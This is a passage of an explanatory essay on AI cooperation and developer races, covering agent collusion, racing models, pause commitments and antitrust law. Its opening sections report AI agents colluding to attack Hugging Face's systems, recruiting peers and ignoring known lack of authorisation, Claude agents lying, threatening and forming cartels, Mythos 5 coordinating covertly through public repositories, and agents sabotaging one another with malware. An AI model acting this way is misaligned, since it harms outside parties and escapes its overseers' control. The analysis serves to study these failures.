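The same essay proposes that OpenAI trained the model in groups whose members shared their rewards. Suppose five agents each have a 10 per cent chance of solving a task alone, so that the group expects 0.5 solutions. If one agent gave up its own chance to run an experiment that raised the other four to 30 per cent, the group would expect 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. Volunteering would reduce that agent's expected reward from 0.1 to 0 if it were rewarded only for its own answer, but increase it from 0.5 to 1.2 if every member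 received the group's total. Such shared-reward training would reinforce self-sacrifice, and the habit might persist in a test where agents no longer shared rewards.

OpenAI has confirmed part of this. It trains models to delegate work to other agents and believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from that training. It has not said that agents shared rewards, and it removed some details of the research model's training from the investigators' report.

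A reader of the essay suggests a simpler explanation, that training taught agents to follow instructions they find in their surroundings, whoever wrote them. If shared rewards are the cause, agents should sacrifice themselves when they think the group will benefit, whereas if obedience is the cause, they should do so when told to. The incident contains examples of both. The first volunteers acted on their own initiative and described it as altruism, while many later ones gave in to recruiters.

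*Liquid intelligence* rejects altruism as an explanation because the agents showed no concern for the humans running the company. It suggests that the agents had only a weak sense of where one ended and another began, so each absorbed the others' messages into its own work. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests that calling themselves a swarm may have led the agents to put the collective first. Neither explanation has been tested. The agents' lack of concern for the humans also doesn't rule out altruism, because altruism can be limited to members of a group.

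Rao, in *Walter Mitty effects in AI incident*, describes a wider dispute between people who see the beginnings of a machine civilisation and security sceptics who see poor isolation, exposed passwords and an irresponsible test. The sceptics are right that better isolation would have prevented the attack. But agents that have to work together cannot be isolated from one another, so the remedy in those cases depends on why the agents cooperated in the attack. If they were seeking a score, developers should reward agents for stopping when a task is impossible. If they were obeying one another, developers need to teach agents whose instructions to follow. Neither measure would be enough if training had given them a general preference for helping other AI systems.

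### Collusion in other settings

The incident had no control group, so it can't show what would have happened if the agents had been less willing to help. Experiments on pricing are better controlled. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level although nobody had told them to collude, and harmless-looking changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. Fish and colleagues knew the competitive price and could rule out changes in costs, unlike the researchers who studied German petrol stations.

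Training can also produce cartels. Anderson reports that Claude models lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents run competing vending businesses. Anthropic blamed training in business skills and training in resisting hostile agents. It left both out when it trained Claude Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared. This is good evidence that the training was responsible, but it doesn't show which kind mattered more.

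Like OpenAI's models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 engaged in unauthorised coordination. In cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute, instances of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs.

After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. This is encouraging for ordinary use, but it does not show how a model would behave after several hundred of its peers had started an attack and asked it to join.

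### In-group favouritism

The Center for AI Safety's textbook, which includes the chapter *Cooperation*, argues that the mechanisms that produce cooperation can also produce favouritism towards an in-group. For example, natural selection can favour helping a relative when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the loss to the helper. An animal that dies to save four siblings, each with a one-in-two chance of carrying the same gene, saves two copies of the gene on average and loses one. The same process does not favour helping a stranger. Competition between groups also rewards members for helping each other, and it can reward them for harming outsiders.

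Identical copies of a model have a relatedness of 1, so this rule favors any help that benefits the recipient more than it harms the helper. Humans would count as distant relatives at best. The analogy is loose, because developers choose what to reward and models do not reproduce. But a developer that rewards copies of a model for their joint success creates much the same pressure, and the reward does not require the copies to care about anyone outside the group.

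The July agents fit this pattern closely. They shared their discoveries, apologised for false alarms and kept promises to one another while breaking into the systems of a company that had done them no harm. Selfish agents would have been less dangerous, because the experiments needed volunteers and the attack needed agents that freely shared what they found. This is the main objection to making AI systems more cooperative in general.

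Agents that pursue only their own assignments can also do serious damage, so it does not follow from the attack that developers should train agents not to cooperate. Anderson describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents shared a codebase but had conflicting goals, such as converting it to different programming languages. The agents tried to shut each other down and escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware.

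### Cooperation that outsiders could accept

Supporters of cooperative AI can reply that they want agents to cooperate only when their principals and the outsiders affected could accept the arrangement if they understood it, which is narrower than a willingness to help peers. Both groups must be able to accept it. Two shopkeepers might be delighted if their pricing agents formed a cartel, but this would harm their customers. Agents that shared answers in a test might deceive the developer that ran it without harming any outsider.

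Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) already asks Claude to treat other agents much as it would treat colleagues, with courtesy and reasonable good faith but also some caution. It tells Claude not to help other AI systems, including copies of itself, to behave unsafely, and to report such behaviour to its principals. It suggests judging a message between agents by whether those principals would approve of it if they fully understood it. If an agent passes on an approval it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat it only as a report that someone approved. Under that rule, the GO with a six-minute deadline would not have counted as approval.

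OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour, the *Model Spec*, give no authority by default to instructions that a model finds in documents or tool outputs. The agents read the message board through their tools, so they should have treated its assignments as information rather than orders. Since the attack, OpenAI has been building training exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions and stay within their original task even when peers are persuasive.

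Distrust can also cause problems. Training against hostile agents was one of the two suspected causes of the Claude cartels, and an agent that learns to resist pressure from others may also become harder for its own developer to correct.

Many of the July agents recognised that Hugging Face had not agreed to the attack and that OpenAI would not want it, but continued anyway. Written rules will therefore help only if training makes agents follow them under pressure from a group.

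In one hopeful episode, an agent wanted to use a hacked system to email the owner of a private dataset and ask for access. It was unsure whether this was acceptable, so it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. Deferring to peers had led many agents to join the attack, and here it stopped one of them from deceiving a stranger. But Wijk and colleagues think the agent that vetoed the email probably took part in the attack too.

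## A model of developers who race and cut safety

Companies that train AI agents compete with one another while deciding how carefully to test and isolate those agents. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reduces this situation to a small mathematical model in which every team wants to avoid disaster, but competition leads them to risk it anyway. Much of the later work on AI races extends this model or disputes its conclusions.

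### How the race works

Several teams are trying to build the first transformative AI system. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome: its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

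A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Enmity is therefore a team's loss when a rival wins safely, as a fraction of its loss in a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the stronger one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the weaker team can let it win, which is worth (1 − e)s. Or it can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is worth almost s − Δ. It prefers to lose as long as

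(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which rearranges to s ≤ Δ/e.

In equilibrium the leader chooses the highest safety that satisfies this, Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e exceeds 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The weaker team gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 if it loses. It could win only with a safety below 0.2, which would give it less than 0.2. Both teams would prefer the leader to be fully safe, because the leader would get 1 instead of 0.4 and the weaker team 0.5 instead of 0.2. But if the leader tried this, the weaker team could win with a safety just below 0.8 and get almost 0.8 instead of 0.5.

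### What makes the race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't even know their own. In the last case, all n teams choose the same safety level s. Cutting it by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth es. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), and teams choose full safety if µ/(en) exceeds 1.

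Their formulas give the following chances of disaster, in per cent.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60 | 67 | 67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 19 | 23 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 23 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 78 | 67 |

Lower enmity makes the race safer, and so does a higher µ, which means that skill matters more and cutting corners gains less. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. At a µ of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent.

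Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know how strong they are, because they can't tell whether cutting safety would change the outcome. When all capabilities are public, two closely matched teams know that they are close, and both cut safety heavily. Public knowledge is usually the most dangerous case, but it can be safer than private knowledge when µ and enmity are both low (last row of the table).

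### Five factors that help developers cooperate

The five factors that Askell and colleagues list correspond to the terms of a prisoner's dilemma, and the racing model can supply the payoffs. A developer cooperates by investing acceptably in safety. Suppose two equally capable teams with an enmity of 0.5 can choose only full safety or a safety of 0.9, and a coin toss settles a tie. If both are fully safe, each expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If only one cuts safety, it wins and expects 0.9, while the other expects 0.45. If both cut, each expects 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma because each team does better by cutting safety whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cut than if neither does.

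| Factor | Term in the game | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p, the chance a team gives to its rival cooperating | varies |
| Shared upside | a, the payoff when both cooperate (higher is better) | 0.75 |
| Low exposure | b, the payoff from cooperating alone (higher is better) | 0.45 |
| Low advantage | c, the payoff from defecting alone (lower is better) | 0.9 |
| Shared downside | d, the payoff when both defect (lower is better) | 0.675 |

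A team that thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p does better by cooperating when pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d. When defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does, as it does here, no amount of trust is enough. If enmity falls to 0.1, the payoffs a, b, c and d become 0.95, 0.81, 0.9 and 0.855, and a team does better by cooperating if it thinks its rival is at least 48 per cent likely to do the same. So in a single race, building trust helps only once the payoffs are favourable enough.

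Askell and colleagues add that cooperation is harder when the front-runners are close, because each has more to gain by cutting safety alone and so less reason to trust the other. They argue that drug companies, which also value speed, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers set a minimum. Industries can also regulate themselves, with mixed success. The American nuclear industry's programme has a better reputation than the chemical industry's, perhaps because a government regulator can back it with sanctions.

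### When more information makes a race safer

The finding about information depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model. Public knowledge of capabilities can still be riskier than private knowledge if small leads decide the race. If luck matters more, closely matched rivals gain less by cutting safety, and public knowledge becomes safer. Complete ignorance of capabilities is still at least as safe as private knowledge.

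They illustrate the benefit of openness with the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States rushed to build missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four.

Teams in these models choose their safety once, but the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and a disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it. Suppose racing would raise both firms' profits by 10 per cent a year, and safety research can keep up with only half that speed. At the safe pace, profits grow 5 percentage points a year more slowly, so the firms prefer it if racing carries a constant disaster risk of more than 5 per cent a year.

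Firms that prefer a safe pace may still race. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium when risk is low and pacing is the only one when risk is high, while either can occur in between. Pacing becomes harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is almost the reverse of the older model's warning about too much information. The results differ because firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to what they learn by restraining themselves, as players do in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. That seems closer to the situation of companies that release a new AI system every few months, while the older model better describes a final sprint.

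A safety warning can also reveal a developer's progress to its competitors. When Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that an unreleased model had found serious flaws in widely used software, it also told competitors that it had built such a model. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can prove a danger exists but may reveal that it is ahead by doing so. In the model, advanced laboratories stay silent more often because they have the most to lose if a rival speeds up.

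Even so, voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk of an accident if laboratories warn only to prevent one. A laboratory would then warn only when the protection mattered more to it than the disadvantage of a faster rival. Paying laboratories to report dangers can undo this guarantee, because they may then issue warnings that do more to speed up rivals than to protect anyone.

### Would a worse disaster slow the race?

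In the original model, if a disaster becomes worse while losing to a rival stays as bad as before, enmity falls and teams choose more safety. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar conclusion for two states that must either pause or race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If catastrophe is bad enough, each state pauses out of self-interest. If it is somewhat less bad, each may pause only if it trusts the other to do so. Under other conditions, only the leading state pauses, or both race.

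A pause based on trust is possible partly because the model gives states only two choices. In the example with an enmity of 0.1, a team facing a fully safe rival gets 0.95 by matching it and 0.9 by cutting safety to 0.9. But if it could cut safety only to 0.99, it would win and get 0.99. Such agreements therefore depend on the parties being able to detect small violations.

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a worse disaster doesn't slow the race at all. Suppose a rival will soon deploy a dangerous system whatever you do, and there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster whoever deploys first. You would suffer equally from the disaster in either case, so it doesn't affect which choice is better. Deploying first is better by 70 per cent of the value of the prize, whether the harm from the disaster would be ten times that value or a thousand times.

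The disagreement is about whether restraint changes anything. If slowing down leads the rival to slow down too, or makes the winning system safer, the disaster no longer cancels out. Tan assumes that a race is already under way and that the rival will accelerate regardless. That may be true in the last few weeks before a decisive breakthrough, but it is a poor assumption for years of development in which companies watch and respond to one another. Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment and having winners share the prize. Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, but Tan replies that liability could still deter developers beforehand, since they can't know how bad an accident will be.

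In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When there are more firms, each devotes a larger share to speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though each expects success to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. But in this model, a firm that credibly commits to more safety can lead its rivals to slow down.

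One firm slowing down alone may not reduce the risk much. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) simulates three laboratories during the period when AI goes from automating the engineering work in AI research to surpassing human scientists in every field. When the laboratories race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If all three followed a rule that maximised their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4 per cent. If only one follows the rule, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less.

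In the simulation, devoting more computing power to safety does not replace slowing down. If every laboratory had to use a quarter of its computing power for safety research but could still race, the risk would fall only to about 54 per cent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a published scenario and set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would choose to race. The simulation can therefore help compare policies, but it isn't evidence of how dangerous the real race is.

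All these models assume that a disaster hurts every competitor, but smaller disasters don't hurt them all. OpenAI's test, for example, led to an attack on Hugging Face. A developer that expects to suffer little from a disaster has more reason to worry about losing the race, which in the original model means higher enmity and less safety. The common rule in Gan's simulation also leaves out losses to everyone outside the three laboratories, so a rule that included them might be even stricter.

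There is little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between a safe move, worth one step, and an unsafe move, worth one and a half. Each unsafe move made it more likely that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Participants behaved no more safely when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60.

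Players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so. The researchers looked for this pattern only after their planned tests had found nothing, but it held across several versions of the analysis. The evidence for the effect in the title, that of race position, is weaker. The estimated effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The risk in this experiment also fell on the player who took it, so the results provide little evidence about disasters that affect everyone.

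### Sharing safety work

Young (2025) argues in *Who's Driving?* that cooperation can become more attractive as more developers take part. In this model, developers decide in each period whether to share what they have learned. Shared knowledge goes into a common pool that helps everyone, but those who share benefit more from it. Each new contributor enlarges the pool, which gives the others more reason to contribute. Safety would then be partly a benefit of joining, rather than only a cost as in the original model.

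Young concludes that full cooperation is an equilibrium if the pool grows fast enough, verification is affordable and punishments are severe enough. Developers must also be patient enough, and this condition has the same form as the one for grim trigger. A more valuable pool raises the payoff from cooperating, so developers need less patience.

The idea is promising, but the model doesn't establish it. The proof is only a sketch, and it relies on a theorem for players who observe one another perfectly, but Young assumes that audits miss a fifth of violations. The payoffs include no chance of disaster. Young also proposes that members share model weights, which would help with safety but also make their systems more capable.

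Gan gives a different reason why sharing might help. If every laboratory published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and each would slow to the pace the common rule sets. In practice, laboratories publish late and keep some findings secret, and foreign rivals can use whatever they publish.

### Does the race have one winner, and does safety always cost speed?

The original model ends when one team wins. Askell and colleagues think AI development may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead. Such a race gives developers more chances to reward or punish one another, which should make cooperation easier. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that firms may even wait too long to enter the market, because each hopes to learn from the others' experiments.

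It could also weaken each developer's reason to be careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider races in which the loser's precautions matter too, because both sides run dangerous tests. Each side then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. When both sides' precautions matter equally, enmity is at its maximum, and neither side knows its own capability, each may choose only half as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions mattered.

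The model is also too simple if it assumes that safety always slows development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the Hugging Face attack forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Better isolation might have saved OpenAI time. Some safety work also improves the product, because customers need systems that do what they ask. But a developer would do that work without any agreement. The racing model applies to precautions beyond that point, which delay release.

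### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, believes that competition can also make developers safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market forces then push others to adopt it. The phrase doesn't refer to building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

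The main mechanism is recruitment. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and competitors can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

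Suppose, in the racing model, that the recruits and customers a team gains through safety make up for half the speed it loses. Cutting safety then gains the team half as much speed, so a given lead protects the leader twice as well. In the worked example, the leader would choose a safety of 0.8 instead of 0.4, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60 to 20 per cent. If the recruits and customers made up for all the lost speed, every team would choose full safety.

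The size of the effect in practice is uncertain. Amodei offers personal experience, not measurements, and recruits and customers can reward only the precautions they can see. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence on how well these work in the long term is limited.

Critics doubt that rivals will copy a practice that puts them at a disadvantage. *Anthropic has solved alignment*, a forum post whose defence of the company may be ironic, says that competitors did not match Anthropic's promise to pause in certain circumstances, so the promise became "a unilateral handicap, not a coordination mechanism". *Two Anthropics* argues that the theory conflicts with what the company has become, citing a valuation that reached $380 billion by February 2026. Both sides could be partly right,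 since a rival may copy a practice that helps it recruit but refuse one that could make it lose the lead.

Amodei concedes that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but also accelerates the whole field by being ahead. The original model can't capture this acceleration, because it doesn't represent time and safety depends only on the winner's choice. In Gan's simulation, safety knowledge takes time to accumulate, so a company that set a good example but shortened the race could still leave everyone in more danger. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but now also wants legislation to limit the pace of development.

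## Promises to stop or pause, and competition law

A developer that is behind can make a race safer by promising to drop out. In the racing model, both teams would do better if the weaker one could commit to letting the leader win, provided the leader was fully safe. But once the leader slowed down, the weaker team would gain by breaking that commitment, so the leader needs some reason to believe the promise.

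### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI made a promise of this kind in its 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles. The company feared that the last stage of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) would leave too little time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. The details would depend on the case, but the promise would typically take effect once the other project was more likely than not to succeed within two years.

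The Charter doesn't specify who decides whether a rival is value-aligned, and a company can nearly always find something wrong with a competitor's values. The rival's chance of success depends largely on unpublished work, so OpenAI might not know until long afterwards that the trigger had been met. "Assisting" could mean anything from lending a few researchers to handing over computing power and models. The promise also doesn't apply to a careless rival, which OpenAI would remain free to race.

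In April 2026, OpenAI published a new set of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which leaves out the promise. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is closer to a joint pause than to stepping aside for a rival, and Altman names no condition that would trigger it. Euronews (2026) reported the change as the end of the promise. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August, so it is unclear whether the company considers itself bound by the promise.

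### Pausing when a model fails a test

The Charter's promise requires one developer to stop competing. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a five-step scheme in which all frontier developers would pause whenever one of them discovers a sufficiently dangerous capability.

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws, manipulating people or helping to develop biological weapons.
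2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and doesn't release it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to any already in use, and holds back related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and take the same measures with their own similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the failed model, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer, preferably with a third party overseeing the work.
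5. Developers resume work only when they meet a safety threshold, which may need to be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

This scheme differs from a general moratorium because developers pause only after a failed test. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused, as Felstead (2026) recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* A conditional pause restricts developers less, because they can keep working until somebody finds a specific danger.

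Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who has the power to make a pause happen.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who checks compliance | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or a third party | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, who can impose contractual penalties | The developers together |
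| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | A regulator |

Voluntary pausing is the easiest arrangement to start but the weakest, because a developer that writes its own tests can, deliberately or not, write tests that its models pass. A contract to pause is stronger, but in many countries a court can't easily force a company to honor it, so a developer could pay the penalty and continue development.

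Alaga and Schuett find the mutual auditor particularly promising, because every developer faces the same tests and thresholds. If developers hired different auditors, a developer that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up. But companies may hesitate to give a single auditor the power to cost them billions of dollars. Testing is also risky, because an auditor has to draw out the dangerous behaviour to measure it. The later attack on Hugging Face, for example, began during a test of hacking ability.

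The scheme leaves open its two hardest questions, which are how dangerous a model must be to trigger a pause and which other models count as similar. Whether the scheme works could depend on the second, because a rival that wanted to keep training would have a strong incentive to argue that its model was different.

### Anthropic's conditional offer

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that if reliable verification existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic wants the world to have the option of slowing down so that safety research and social institutions can catch up. The paper warns that AI systems may become able to design and build their own successors without human help. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added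 to the company's codebase.

This is more a forecast of Anthropic's own behaviour than a promise, and its conditions are demanding. Several well-resourced developers in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to confirm that the others had stopped. Anthropic points out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. A credible pause would also need rules for what starts it, what ends it and who settles disputes. Alaga and Schuett suggest ways to settle disputes, including who would do it, but nobody has agreed on the thresholds.

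Anthropic could pause alone at any time. It argues that this would achieve much less, because it would change which company leads without giving the wider world a way to decide what to do next. Gan's simulation supports this, but the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggests that a pause by one company might still slow its rivals if they believed it would last.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, has also come to depend more on what rivals do. The October 2024 version allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. The February 2026 version dropped the earlier promise to stop alone if safeguards fell short. It kept a narrower promise to delay development if Anthropic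 believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This narrower promise fits the racing model, in which a team with a large lead can take more precautions. But it offers little protection when the leaders are close together, which is when the racing model predicts the most danger.

### Who goes first?

A promise to pause only if a rival pauses protects the company that makes it from pausing alone. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, where pausing counts as cooperating, such a company should never receive the payoff of 0. If only one company makes the promise and its rival believes it, the rival does best by pausing, because it gets 3 by pausing and 1 by racing.

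However, if both companies make the same promise, they can both keep it while racing for ever, because each is waiting for the other. The winning strategy in Glass's experiment was ambiguous in the same way when it played a copy of itself. A language model acted as judge there and chose sharing, but rival companies have no such judge.

Is it worth going first? Suppose each month is one round of the game, and a company values each month at 90 per cent of the one before. If both companies race, each gets 1 a month. A company that pauses for one month while its rival races gets 0 instead, so it loses 1. If the rival then joins the pause, the company gains 2 in every later month, which is worth

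2 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 18.

Going first is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the rival follows is more than one in eighteen, assuming the company can return to the race undamaged if the rival refuses. If the lost month instead puts the company out of the race for good, a failed pause is worth 0. Racing on is worth 10 in total and a successful pause 27, so the rival must be at least 37 per cent likely to follow. A developer that expects AI to speed up its own improvement has good reason to fear this permanent loss.

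The more companies a pause needs, the more tempting it is for each to wait before joining. If it needs five companies and each is 80 per cent likely to join, independently of the others, the chance that all five join is about one in three.

Secret violations are another danger. A company that secretly keeps working gets 5 a month until the others notice and 1 a month from then on, compared with 3 a month for honouring the pause. If they take k months to notice and δ is the value of next month relative to this one, honouring the pause pays at least as well when

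3 ≥ 5(1 − δᵏ) + δᵏ, which rearranges to δᵏ ≥ 0.5.

With a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, the pause holds if violations take six months to detect but not if they take seven. It is therefore reasonable for Anthropic to insist on verification, though this also gives the company a reason to continue development for now.

No company has to pause first if a shared trigger makes them all pause at once. In coordinated pausing, that trigger is a failed test. It could also be the last company's signature on a contract that takes effect only when all have signed, or the date on which a law starts to apply to all of them.

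A conditional promise requires almost nothing of a company until the conditions are met, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do then. The money and effort the company spends on making those conditions achievable are better evidence. Anthropic said it would research verification and bring policymakers and other AI companies together to discuss coordination.

### Why a joint pause may be illegal

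Even if the leading developers overcame these obstacles and signed a contract to pause, they might be breaking US law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main law against cartels, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering any justification.

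Agreements to limit output usually belong to the second group, because competitors that all sell less can all charge more. Felstead, a lawyer at the Center for Law & AI Risk, points out that a joint pause has the same form, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products, and customers get them later or not at all. A court that looked only at the form would not ask whether the products were dangerous.

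Even under the rule of reason, safety may be a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, so the engineers could not defend the ban by arguing that competition was too dangerous in their industry.

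Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had bought nothing from them. But a company's lawyers also have to consider that a lawsuit could last for years and end in triple damages, and that state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government chooses not to.

The legal risk depends on which version of coordinated pausing the developers choose. Voluntary pausing carries little risk because each company decides for itself and makes no agreement. A contract among the developers carries the most risk. Alaga and Schuett, who stress that they are not antitrust experts, expected separate contracts with a third party to avoid the legal risk. Felstead finds that arrangement easier to defend but not clearly safe, because one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products.

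Firm commitments, notices to rivals, verification and penalties would all make a promise to pause more believable, but Felstead observes that they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. The Charter's promise could have run into the same problem, since OpenAI planned to work out the details of how it would "stop competing" in agreements with the other project.

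### Safer kinds of cooperation

Most safety cooperation doesn't require anyone to hold back a product. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists several other forms: testing models together, reporting accidents to one another, exchanging safety methods, pooling computing power, building models for safety research and setting technical standards. He examines how cooperation might break the law if companies limit output, fix prices, divide up the market or share commercially sensitive information.

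Cooperation carries the least legal risk when each company remains free to decide what to sell, when and at what price. A company can tell a rival how to test whether a model can help make a biological weapon, and both remain free to compete. But if it shares the release date or price of its next model, that could help the two avoid competing. Standards fall somewhere in between. A common test for dangerous capabilities may be harmless, but a rule that no company releases a model until every company has passed the test comes close to a joint pause.

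Felstead concludes in his 2025 paper that fear of a lawsuit can deter useful cooperation even when it is legal. He wants Congress to consider protections modelled on existing laws for joint research and information sharing, and regulators to explain what they will allow. In a March 2026 article for Lawfare, he pointed to the antitrust exemption for sharing cybersecurity information as one possible model.

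In 2000, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission published guidelines acknowledging that collaboration between competitors can benefit consumers. They withdrew the guidelines in 2024, and by June 2026 had opened a public inquiry into whether to replace them. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, urged the agencies to give companies more certainty about safety testing and common standards.

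In April 2026, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said his team discussed the issue every day. According to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), he wanted the American industry to be strong but also to keep companies from breaking the law when they shared information or worked together. Companies could not tell from these remarks which conversations were legally safe.

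### Do developers need an exemption?

In September 2026, Amodei called for slower development of the most advanced AI systems. He wrote that government mediation would help and that companies would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law for some safety conversations, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation.

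The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, went further, saying that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to coordinate on safety. He cited the airline industry as a precedent, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

Lehane and Amodei may both be right, because they may have been talking about different things. Airlines can exchange information about accidents without agreeing to fly less. The airline example supports sharing safety information, but it doesn't show that competitors are allowed to agree on how fast to improve their products.

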